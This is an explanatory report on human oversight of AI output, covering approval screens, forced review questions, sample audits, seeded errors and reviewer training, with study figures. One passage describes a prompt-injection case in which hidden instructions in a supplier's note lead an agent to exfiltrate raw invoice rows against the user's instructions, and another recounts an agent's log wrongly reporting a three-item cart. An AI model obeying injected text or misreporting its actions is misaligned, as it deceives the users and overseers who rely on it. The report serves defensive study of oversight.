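Ghosh and colleagues tested forced questions with 214 people recruited online. Participants reviewed AI-written drafts for five writing tasks, each with a plan listing the steps the AI proposed to follow. Three of the tasks had a planted error, such as a flawed or unnecessary step in the plan. One group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, another had to say what would change if one step were different, and a third had to do both. A fourth group had no forced questions.

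People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts and were more accurate overall than people who answered the what-if questions. But neither group differed reliably in accuracy or overreliance from people who had no questions. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is easy to read as an improvement over having no forced step. In one adjusted analysis, the group with these questions was less accurate than the group with none. This conflicts with the unadjusted figures, so neither result is safe to rely on.

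Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, even though the people who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often. An organisation that chooses a forced step by asking reviewers which they prefer could therefore choose badly. The questions may differ in effect because identifying the assumptions behind a plan requires a person to look at what the plan contains, and they might notice a step that doesn't belong. Imagining a different plan takes just as much thought but draws attention away from the plan that needs checking.

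### Putting the evidence beside the claim

Another approach is to make the check easier. The screen could show the summary "The tenant asks for a boiler repair by 21 September" beside the line of the letter that contains the date, so the reviewer can see in a few seconds that the letter says the 12th. According to *AI Watchdog*, a set of five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when using them to check the AI took less effort than doing the task without it. A long explanation of why the AI chose the 21st would do little good if reading it takes longer than finding the date in the letter.

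Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval screen matters. One of their scenarios shows why a short prompt may not be enough. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent asks permission to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Even a careful reader could not spot the problem from the request alone.

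The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens. The simplest had a short description of the action. The next added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also had the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The volunteer still had to judge whether that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests were unsafe.

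| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers with the consequence screen approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those with the short description. The plain log alone produced nearly three-quarters of that improvement. Volunteers took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with the short description. The further gain from organising the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There is slightly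 stronger evidence that the consequence screen was faster than the log, but only by about five seconds.

The experiment gives fairly good reason to show reviewers the facts, but only weak reason to prefer one arrangement of them. It had just 20 people for each screen, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Both of the fuller screens worked less well for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

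The approval rate for legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, though chance could explain the fall. If the fall is real, it matters a lot when unsafe requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about 3 more unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. This may be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, where a wrongful approval may be impossible to undo but a wrongful refusal causes a delay. People may also pay less attention when 1 in 100 requests is unsafe than the volunteers did when half were.

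### When a better display makes people too sure

Every statement on the consequence screen was correct, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if the screen were wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, using an agent that answers questions with a web browser. Early in the research, one participant had the agent order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, the cart contained three items. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two.

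The researchers then designed a new display for checking the agent's answers. It listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the relevant screenshots and websites. A green tick marked each requirement the agent reported meeting, whether or not it had. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

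When participants caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. They were 77% accurate with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Judging from the percentages, they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

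Participants' average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. With 12 participants, the size of the increase is very uncertain. But raising confidence without reducing missed errors would be a bad result for a review screen, because confident reviewers have less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

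The ticks are a conclusion from the system that the participants were supposed to check, whereas a line from the tenant's letter is evidence that the reviewer can judge for herself. A quotation written by the AI would lose this advantage because the AI can invent one, so the software should copy the passage directly from the source. The reviewer also needs to see the surrounding text, because even a genuine passage may be the wrong one, such as the date of an earlier repair.

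### Steps that help and steps that get in the way

A reviewer deciding whether to check compares the effort of approving without looking, of checking, and of dealing with any error she finds. Each forced step changes at least one of these.

| Step | Main change in effort | How someone can still avoid verifying |
|---|---|---|
| A correction or reason needed only for rejection | Disagreeing takes more work | Accept the output |
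| Source must be open before approval | Approving without looking takes slightly more work | Open it and look away |
| Minimum viewing time | Approving without looking takes longer | Do something else while waiting |
| Own answer before seeing the AI's | Approving without looking takes more work, and part of the check is already done | Guess, then adopt the AI's answer |
| Source passage beside each claim | Checking takes less work | Trust the passage without reading it |

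On this evidence, putting the source passage beside the claim is the most promising step, because it helps people who want to check and gives those who don't less reason to avoid checking. Asking reviewers for their own answer first is worth trying when that answer is short, though it has worked poorly with language models so far. A form that appears only after a rejection is worth avoiding unless false corrections are a bigger problem than missed errors.

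The housing office could combine these ideas to check deadlines. The software would show the reviewer the relevant part of the letter, and she would type the date she finds there before seeing the AI's date. Reviewers would type the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, and the software would send any mismatch to a colleague. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on AI output, so the office would have to test whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.

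It would also need a separate step to catch omissions, since the software can't put a passage beside a claim the summary doesn't make. As in the Purolea case, the reviewer would have to start from the source, for example by marking each request and sign of urgency in the letter before she sees the summary. That may be worth doing only for letters where a missing fact could hurt someone.

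## How can an organisation find out whether its reviewers catch errors?

To test its new deadline screen, the housing office would need to know what share of errors its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from sign-offs and usage logs. An auditor can measure this by working out the right answer afterwards for some of the outputs, as in sample re-checks and blind re-review, or by planting outputs she already knows are wrong.

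### Re-checking a sample

The simplest audit starts with a list of everything reviewers accepted in, say, a week. The auditor, who shouldn't be one of those reviewers, picks outputs from the list at random and checks each one in full against its source. The share she finds wrong is an estimate of how much error reaches the people who rely on the outputs.

*A prebill control plane for record integrity* (Smith and Judeh, 2026) proposes an audit like this for hospital records that AI helped to write. A clinician or documentation specialist would sort the factual statements in a finished record into supported, unsupported and indeterminate, and the hospital would report the indeterminate ones separately. The article presents no data, and its first author works for a company in the field. The third category is still useful, because without it the auditor has to guess whether vague statements are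 supported.

The main weakness of sampling is that most accepted outputs are right. In the worked example from the first section, where reviewers never reject a right output, full checking leaves 10 wrong outputs among 960 accepted ones. If reviewers approve 40% of outputs unchecked, 26 of 976 accepted outputs are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain about 1 error on average after full checking and about 3 after the week of skipped checks. It would contain none at all with a probability of (950/960)^100, or 35%, after full checking, and (950/976)^100, or 7%, after the skipped checks. (These formulas treat each draw as independent. For 100 different outputs from a single week, the exact figures are 33% and 6%.)

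The sample barely distinguishes a good week from a bad one. Even if an auditor recognised every error she saw, raising the alarm at three or more errors would catch only half of the bad weeks and wrongly flag 9% of the good ones. To catch about five in six bad weeks with a similar number of false alarms, she would need to check roughly 400 outputs, which would take 40 hours.

Suppose she finds one error in her 100. The true error rate among accepted outputs could plausibly be from almost zero to 5.4%. If reviewers corrected 40 errors that week, their miss rate could be from about 1% to 57%.

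### What a clean sample proves

If *n* random checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is the error rate *p* at which a sample of *n* would contain no errors 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A sample of 100 with no errors therefore rules out only error rates above 3%, so it cannot rule out the bad week's rate of 2.7%. The auditor would need 300 error-free checks to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

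Lawyers have a similar problem in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Software often ranks the documents by likely relevance, and people read only the high-ranked ones. To find out what they have missed, lawyers can read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share of discarded documents that are relevant is called the elusion rate.

A poor search can still have a low elusion rate because the discarded pile is so large. If a legal team finds 1,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others, an elusion rate of 1% means it missed another 1,000, half of the total. The error rate among accepted AI outputs can mislead auditors in the same way. In the bad week, only 2.7% of accepted outputs were wrong, but reviewers had missed 52% of the errors.

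Researchers who use AI to sort academic papers also risk discarding relevant ones. Moghaddam and Alipour describe a review of opioid policies in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles. A validation study estimated a false exclusion rate of zero, with an upper bound of 5%. If that bound refers to the excluded articles, up to about 2,100 of them could have been relevant.

### Checking without seeing the first answer

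An auditor who re-checks accepted outputs may be less careful because she knows a colleague has already approved them. Blind re-review avoids this by giving a second person only the source and the task, from which she produces her own answer. A third person then compares the two answers, preferably without knowing which is which, and settles any differences by checking the source.

Blind re-review works best for short answers, such as the deadline in a tenant's letter. For a long summary, the second person could list the facts that a good summary must include. Because she starts from the source, she can also find omissions. If the sample includes rejected outputs, blind re-review can also measure false corrections. It won't detect errors that both people make, and it can waste time on harmless differences in wording.

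Two independent reviews also let an organisation estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the second person reviews all 1,000 outputs in the example without seeing the first person's results (a real audit would use a sample). Each person finds 40 errors, and 32 of these are the same. The second person found 32 of the first person's 40, or 80%, which suggests that her own 40 are about 80% of all the errors. The total would then be about 40 / 0.8 = 50. Together they found 48, so about 2 remain. This estimate is usually too low, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so both people tend to miss them.

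In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied four radiologists who read the mammograms of 220 women after seeing a first reader's marks. The first reader was either an AI system or another radiologist. In 52 readings the first reader had missed a cancer, and the second reader caught it in 20 of them (38%). Radiologists who read first found about 84% of cancers.

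The second readers may have trusted the absence of a mark, or the missed cancers may have been harder to see. No group of second readers worked blind, so the study can't separate these explanations. In the study, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI rather than a radiologist, after adjusting for whether that reading was right. Most of the difference came from second readers removing the AI's false alarms. The Greek teachers in an earlier section did the reverse with harsh scores, so people don't always defer more to machines. The finding is a reason for an audit to hide a colleague's approval as well as the AI's answer.

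In *LLM-Assisted Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Public Health*, Borges, Machado and colleagues (2026) combined blind checking with a search of discarded records. A language model sorted 1,120 records and selected 349 as relevant. People validated records without seeing the model's decisions and found no further relevant studies among those it had discarded. The value of that result depends on how many discarded records they examined. If they checked 100 and found none relevant, up to 3% of the 771 discarded records, or about 23 studies, could still have been relevant. The team also reviewed all 349 selected records, but that check wasn't really blind, because anyone working through a list of the model's selections knows what it decided.

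### Planting known errors

To test reviewers with seeded errors, someone who knows the work takes mistakes the tool has made, perhaps from outputs that reviewers corrected last year, and builds them into realistic new outputs. The software mixes these into the normal queue, keeps a private list of them, and withdraws each one as soon as a reviewer has decided on it. The auditor then counts how many the reviewers accepted. This measures the miss rate directly, because the auditor already knew that every seeded output was wrong.

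If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they check, those who check everything would catch about 24 of 30 seeded errors. Those who approve 40% of outputs unchecked would catch about 14 (30 × 0.6 × 0.8). This difference of about 10 errors is much larger than the difference between 1 error and 3 errors in a sample.

| | Sample of 100 accepted outputs | 30 seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average result if reviewers check everything | 1 error found | 24 errors caught |
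| Average result if they approve 40% unchecked | 3 errors found | 14 errors caught |
| The auditor raises the alarm at | 3 or more errors found | Fewer than 20 errors caught |
| Chance of a false alarm after full checking | 9% | 3% |
| Chance of an alarm after 40% unchecked | 50% | 97% |
| Checking time | 10 hours for the auditor | Up to 3 hours for reviewers |

Seeded errors work better than the random sample because each one tests whether the reviewer catches it. About 97 of the 100 outputs in the random sample are correct even in the bad week, and a correct output looks the same whether or not anyone checked it.

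The result is still fairly rough. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, their true catch rate could be from about 63% to 90%. Results for individual reviewers are much rougher, because five reviewers sharing 30 errors get only six each. With six errors, about one in ten reviewers whose true catch rate is 80% will catch three or fewer by chance.

An auditor also can't tell from a low score why reviewers missed errors. Reviewers who catch 14 of 30 seeded errors may have skipped 40% of the checks, or they may have checked everything badly. A log of the sources they opened can help to distinguish the two. The auditor should also plant outputs that she knows are right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every output would get a perfect score. Seeded errors can't measure how well reviewers catch a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant, and they can't detect AI output that never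 enters the queue.

### Why people miss rare errors

A catch rate measured when errors are common may not hold when they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for an object in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

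Data from a mobile game about airport screening show a more extreme version of this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little at stake, but *The message matters*, a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, cites earlier research in which rarity caused expert readers to miss cancers.

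One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. They may also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 60 people and concluded that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Simple remedies have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list earlier attempts that didn't solve the problem, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Adding a second searcher had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a set of seven remedies. Only bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

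Becker and colleagues tested a method very close to seeding. Students looked for a rare target letter among similar letters, and the researchers added trials that always contained a target. After each added trial, they showed the student where the target was. In an experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, this raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a reliable increase in false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the added trials worked because they made targets seem more common, rather than because of the feedback alone.

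In another of the experiments, some students' extra trials all contained the same one of the two targets. These students got better at detecting that target but not the other. Eye tracking in the 32-student experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in the extra trials, which may explain the difference. If the housing office plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may get better at finding those but not at noticing an invented repair. Seeded errors should therefore cover every kind of mistake the organisation is worried about.

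Participants in these experiments looked for shapes, which is a different task from comparing a summary with a letter. In experiments on AI assistance, it is also hard to tell whether people miss things because they are rare or because people defer to the AI. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality. They may have thought abnormalities were unlikely, or they may have trusted the AI because it had greatly improved their performance overall.

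If the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improves. Fewer errors can still get through overall. For example, if the better tool produces 10 wrong outputs in 1,000 instead of 50, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, 4 errors get through instead of 10. But the organisation shouldn't assume that the catch rate it measured with the old tool still holds.

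Seeding can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it makes errors more common. In the worked example, adding 30 errors to 1,000 outputs raises the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 7.8%. With a tool that is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the share rises to 3.1%, which could make reviewers noticeably more alert. The measured catch rate would then be realistic only while the seeding continued.

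### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for more than two decades. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer screening the bag decides whether it contains a threat, and the software then reveals that the item was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

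The 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would find. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the test images, and 34% of the images seemed unrealistic. Some objects appeared to pass through a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had used a bag. A screener who learns to spot bad fakes could score well without getting better at finding bombs. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose.

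An organisation that tests reviewers by planting errors in AI output could get a misleading result if it chooses errors that are easy to write. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most copying errors but missed most mistakes that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot, so a test with only copying errors would overstate how well reviewers perform. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks how often screeners detect each test image and may replace those that nearly everyone finds, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO.

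Random samples of reviewed output can also show whether seeded errors are too easy to catch. If reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors and correct 40 real ones, about 10 real errors should have got through. If repeated samples suggest 30, the seeded errors are probably easier to catch than the real ones.

The TSA's tests also broke down without anyone at headquarters noticing. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports sent in no results from projected images in the 2013 fiscal year. At some airports, new X-ray machines weren't compatible with the software, so staff had switched the tests off for long periods. The TSA had no process for checking that every airport reported. (GAO later recorded that the TSA had carried out its recommendation on complete reporting.)

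The agency also runs covert tests, in which people try to carry fake weapons or bombs through a checkpoint. When an outside contractor repeated the tests that local staff had run at 40 airports, screeners did worse. The TSA concluded that the local results were probably inflated, partly because the tests hadn't stayed secret.

GAO's *TSA Covert Testing*, a later report, shows how staff can find out that they are being tested. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener told the auditors that officers often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. An office might reveal its tests just as easily by giving every seeded letter the same reference format or by loading them all on a Monday morning. The TSA's separate inspection team now tests several checkpoints at the same time and leaves after one round,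 because it can't stop news of a test from spreading.

### Objections to testing reviewers

A planted error could end up in real work. This risk is more serious with documents than with baggage, because a fake gun disappears from the screen but a letter with a false eviction date could reach a tenant. At the rate of the example's bad week, reviewers would accept about 16 of the 30 planted errors each week. If the software failed to withdraw 1% of those, one false letter would go out about every six weeks. The office can reduce this risk by using invented tenants with no real address and by blocking outputs with planted errors at the point of sending as well as in the review queue. Where a mistake could kill someone, it would be better to test reviewers on copies outside the live system, although they would then know it was a test.

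Some reviewers will feel that their employer is using planted errors to trap them. That complaint would be fair if the test tempted them to do something they wouldn't otherwise do, but finding errors is already their job. Keeping the whole programme secret is harder to defend. The organisation can announce that it plants errors, explain what it does with the results, and keep only the timing and the examples secret. Reviewers may then be more careful, which is a benefit but makes the score less representative.

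How much reviewers resent being tested probably depends largely on what happens to those who fail. Smith and Judeh suggest testing clinicians and reviewers periodically on matched cases with and without AI, to see whether they are losing the ability to work unaided. They say the purpose is "not individual performance management". In the United States, by contrast, an airport screener who fails a covert test can't perform that function again until they complete remedial training. That seems reasonable when one miss could bring down an aircraft, but six seeded errors are far too few to justify disciplining someone who checks letters.

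Testing also takes reviewers' time. Thirty seeded errors at 6 minutes each take up to 3 hours, compared with 100 hours of normal checking a week. Someone has to write the errors and keep them up to date, which may well take longer than reviewing them. A small team can spread 30 errors over a quarter, at two or three a week, but it will learn about problems more slowly.

### How often, and which outputs

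Evidence on the best interval between audits seems to be lacking, so an organisation has to work it out from the number of checks it needs and the harm a delay could cause. US airports have to monitor the results of projected images every month. A housing office could plant 30 errors a month and re-check 25 randomly chosen accepted outputs a week, or about 300 a quarter. If all 300 were correct, it could say with reasonable confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs were wrong. The office should vary the days, because reviewers will soon notice a fixed schedule.

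The auditor should check a larger share of the outputs that could do the most harm. To estimate the overall error rate, she must weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all the outputs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accepted letters end a tenancy and 900 are routine. She checks 50 of each and finds 2 errors in the tenancy letters (4%) and 1 in the routine ones (2%). The overall estimate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2%, not the 3% she would get by dividing 3 errors by 100 checks.

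She can also look at cases that seem suspicious in the usage log, such as approvals after only four seconds. She should leave these out of the estimate, because she chose them for being unusual.

Auditors may keep testing whatever they are used to testing unless they deliberately choose what to test. The TSA's risk assessment for 2016 described 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for low-risk passengers. GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios in the following year's main testing programme involved such a lane. Officials had relied mostly on their judgement about which procedures screeners often got wrong. An office could similarly spend years testing whether reviewers catch wrong dates while its tool leaves out signs that a tenant is in danger.

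### After a bad result

The first job is to deal with the outputs that people have already used. If 3 of 100 sampled letters are wrong, about 29 of the 976 accepted letters probably are, and the auditor has found only 3 of them. If the three errors have something in common, such as a deadline on the second page, the office can re-check every letter of that kind and contact the tenants affected.

When a reviewer misses a seeded error, the office should look for problems with the task before it blames her. It should check whether she could have found the error from what was on her screen, and whether she had the source and enough time. If most reviewers missed the same error, the instructions or the display are a more likely cause than separate lapses of attention. At a hearing in the U.S. Congress, one member read out the Inspector General's account of covert tests at airports in September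 2015. The Inspector General attributed the failures to technology and procedures as well as human error, so retraining the screeners could have fixed only part of the problem.

The TSA has since made its testers record which task a screener failed, which step went wrong, and the root cause. A housing office could do the same by talking to the reviewer after each missed error and writing a short note. Reviewers would be more honest if they knew that admitting to a skipped check wouldn't automatically get them into trouble.

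After changing the task, the office should test again with new seeded errors, because reviewers will remember the old ones. If one person keeps missing errors that colleagues catch with the same screen and the same time, the cause may be what that person knows or how they work, and training is reasonable to try.

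## What does training change?

Training is the obvious remedy when one reviewer keeps missing errors that colleagues catch. Employers also use it to prevent such misses, partly because a course is easy to buy. Training can mean telling staff that AI makes mistakes, teaching them which mistakes their own tool makes, or having them practise on real examples of its wrong output. Practice takes hours more preparation than a one-sentence warning. Some evidence suggests that it also helps more, but neither makes people reject wrong output reliably.

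### What each role needs to learn

People affect the check in different ways, but a general course teaches them all the same things. The table shows what a housing office could teach four of these people.

| Role | What the training covers | An exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prompts | What the tool is approved for, where it goes wrong, and what to pass on to the reviewer | Ask the tool for "the deadline" in five letters, two of which have none, and see whether it invents a date |
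| Reviewer | What to compare with what, the tool's typical mistakes, and when to ask for help | Check 20 summaries that the tool really produced, half of them wrong, and after each one see the right answer and the line of the letter that proves it |
| Manager who sets targets | How long a proper check takes, and what happens when there isn't time for one | Check ten summaries properly with a stopwatch running, then compare the number the team could check in a week with its target |
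| Auditor | Sampling, writing realistic seeded errors, and what logs can't show | Write five false summaries, mix them with five real mistakes by the tool, and see whether a reviewer can pick out the fakes |

The manager's exercise may well matter most, because reviewers can't use what they have learned if the target leaves no time for it. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser adds that staff should learn to contact a person, instead of arguing with the tool, when it recommends something unusual or suggests skipping a process. He would reward people for reporting odd behaviour in exercises rather than measure how many the tool fooled. This is a practitioner's opinion, and no trials seem to have compared training by role with a general course.

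### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which the only training was a short message before the task. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and sorted images of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease by judging whether each sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, which all had the same mix of dark and light cells.

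In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third saw no figure. On the ten misleading samples, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. These averages fit the abstract's conclusion that emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy, but chance could easily explain the gap between those two groups. The only reliable difference was between the students who read "20% wrong" and those who saw no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the misleading samples. Since the wording about errors costs nothing extra, an employer may as well use it.

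The second experiment tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people, those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the misleading samples, and those who didn't made errors on 30%. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI. The error rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, a difference that chance could explain. People without AI made errors on only 4% of the same samples, so the warning removed little of the harm from using AI.

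Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and gave participants more samples. On samples of the misleading kind, people who had read the warning made errors 15% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who had never used it. The warning may have kept people from carrying the AI's bias into their own decisions, as the researchers infer, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ reliably.

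Students who saw no figure in the first experiment later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. The true rate was 17%, and no other group's estimate was closer. Yet these students had followed the AI's wrong advice most often. Knowing roughly how often it failed didn't help them enough when they judged individual samples.

### Practising on real failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared a warning alone with a warning plus practice. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of the students also faced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and got feedback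 on the faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from practice, but practice lets people experience their first failure where it can't hurt anyone.

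In the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. This time 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, and practice made no difference. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which students saw wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't look more closely at the system when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which part of a tool to distrust and go on trusting the rest. Practice, like seeded errors, should therefore cover every kind of mistake that matters.

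These are small studies of students in a simulator, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 80% and 18% is too wide to put down to chance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a well-known review, states in its abstract that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That claim needs qualifying, because training considerably reduced one form of the bias in these experiments, though it didn't eliminate the bias.

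### Doctors who had taken a course

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received much more instruction than a warning (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

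Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. Graders scored the answers without knowing which recommendations each doctor had received. Doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The averages seem to cover all six cases, so the drop on the three cases with errors was probably larger.

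*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial does show that these doctors could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, including training in critical evaluation. Employers therefore shouldn't treat a certificate from such a course as evidence that someone will catch errors.

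Studies that test the effect of teaching disagree. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a course in AI literacy improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint that found a short course did not reduce students' reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. In Skitka's flight simulator, crews who heard an explanation of automation bias did better than crews who were only told to check. These studies mostly used short tasks with students, and none observed people afterwards at work with a full queue.

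### Why knowledge may not become checking

One likely reason is that the effect of training fades. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, errors on the misleading samples rose between the first and second half of the assisted phase, even among people who had read the warning a few minutes earlier. There is little evidence on how long the effects of better training last, but a course probably loses some of its effect within a year.

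Daily work also does little to reinforce the lesson. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people could learn in a few rounds how much to rely on a language model if they saw the right answer each time. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare outside the study, because people often ask about things they don't know and may learn the truth late or never. A reviewer who approves a wrong date usually hears nothing about it, so she can't tell that approval from a correct one.

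Training doesn't change the workload either. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and beginners become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A reviewer who has 60 hours to do 100 hours of checking will still have 60 hours after the course. Training may help her choose which outputs to skip, but she still can't check them all.

Beliefs about whether checking is worthwhile may matter more than knowledge. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on AI, but not how much. The most important influence it found was students' beliefs about the benefits and drawbacks of AI for them, and it argues that courses which teach only knowledge and skills are unlikely to change those beliefs. The study is correlational, so it can't show that changing them would change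 what students do.

Catching some errors also takes more knowledge of the subject than a course on AI can provide. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting good AI advice and rejecting bad advice (a correlation of 0.37). A reviewer who misses errors because she doesn't understand housing law needs a course on housing law.

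### When people become too suspicious

A course can also make people reject good output. Even without such training, people sometimes wrongly ignore the AI more often than they wrongly follow it. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz problems, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong in 14.6% of cases, and followed unhelpful advice to a wrong answer in about 4%. They would have got more answers right by following the AI, although the study interprets the pattern as a sign of critical thinking, which it may be.

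*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately. Psychologists have a standard way to combine the two results, which distinguishes greater skill from greater suspicion:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ (pronounced "d-prime") means that someone is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Suppose that an office tries two courses and gets these results:

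| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| After course A | 80% | 25% | 1.5 |
| After course B | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |

Both courses halve the miss rate, from 40% to 20%. But course A makes people more likely to reject any output, without making them better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs a week are wrong, people who took course A catch 10 more errors a week than before and make about 140 more false corrections.

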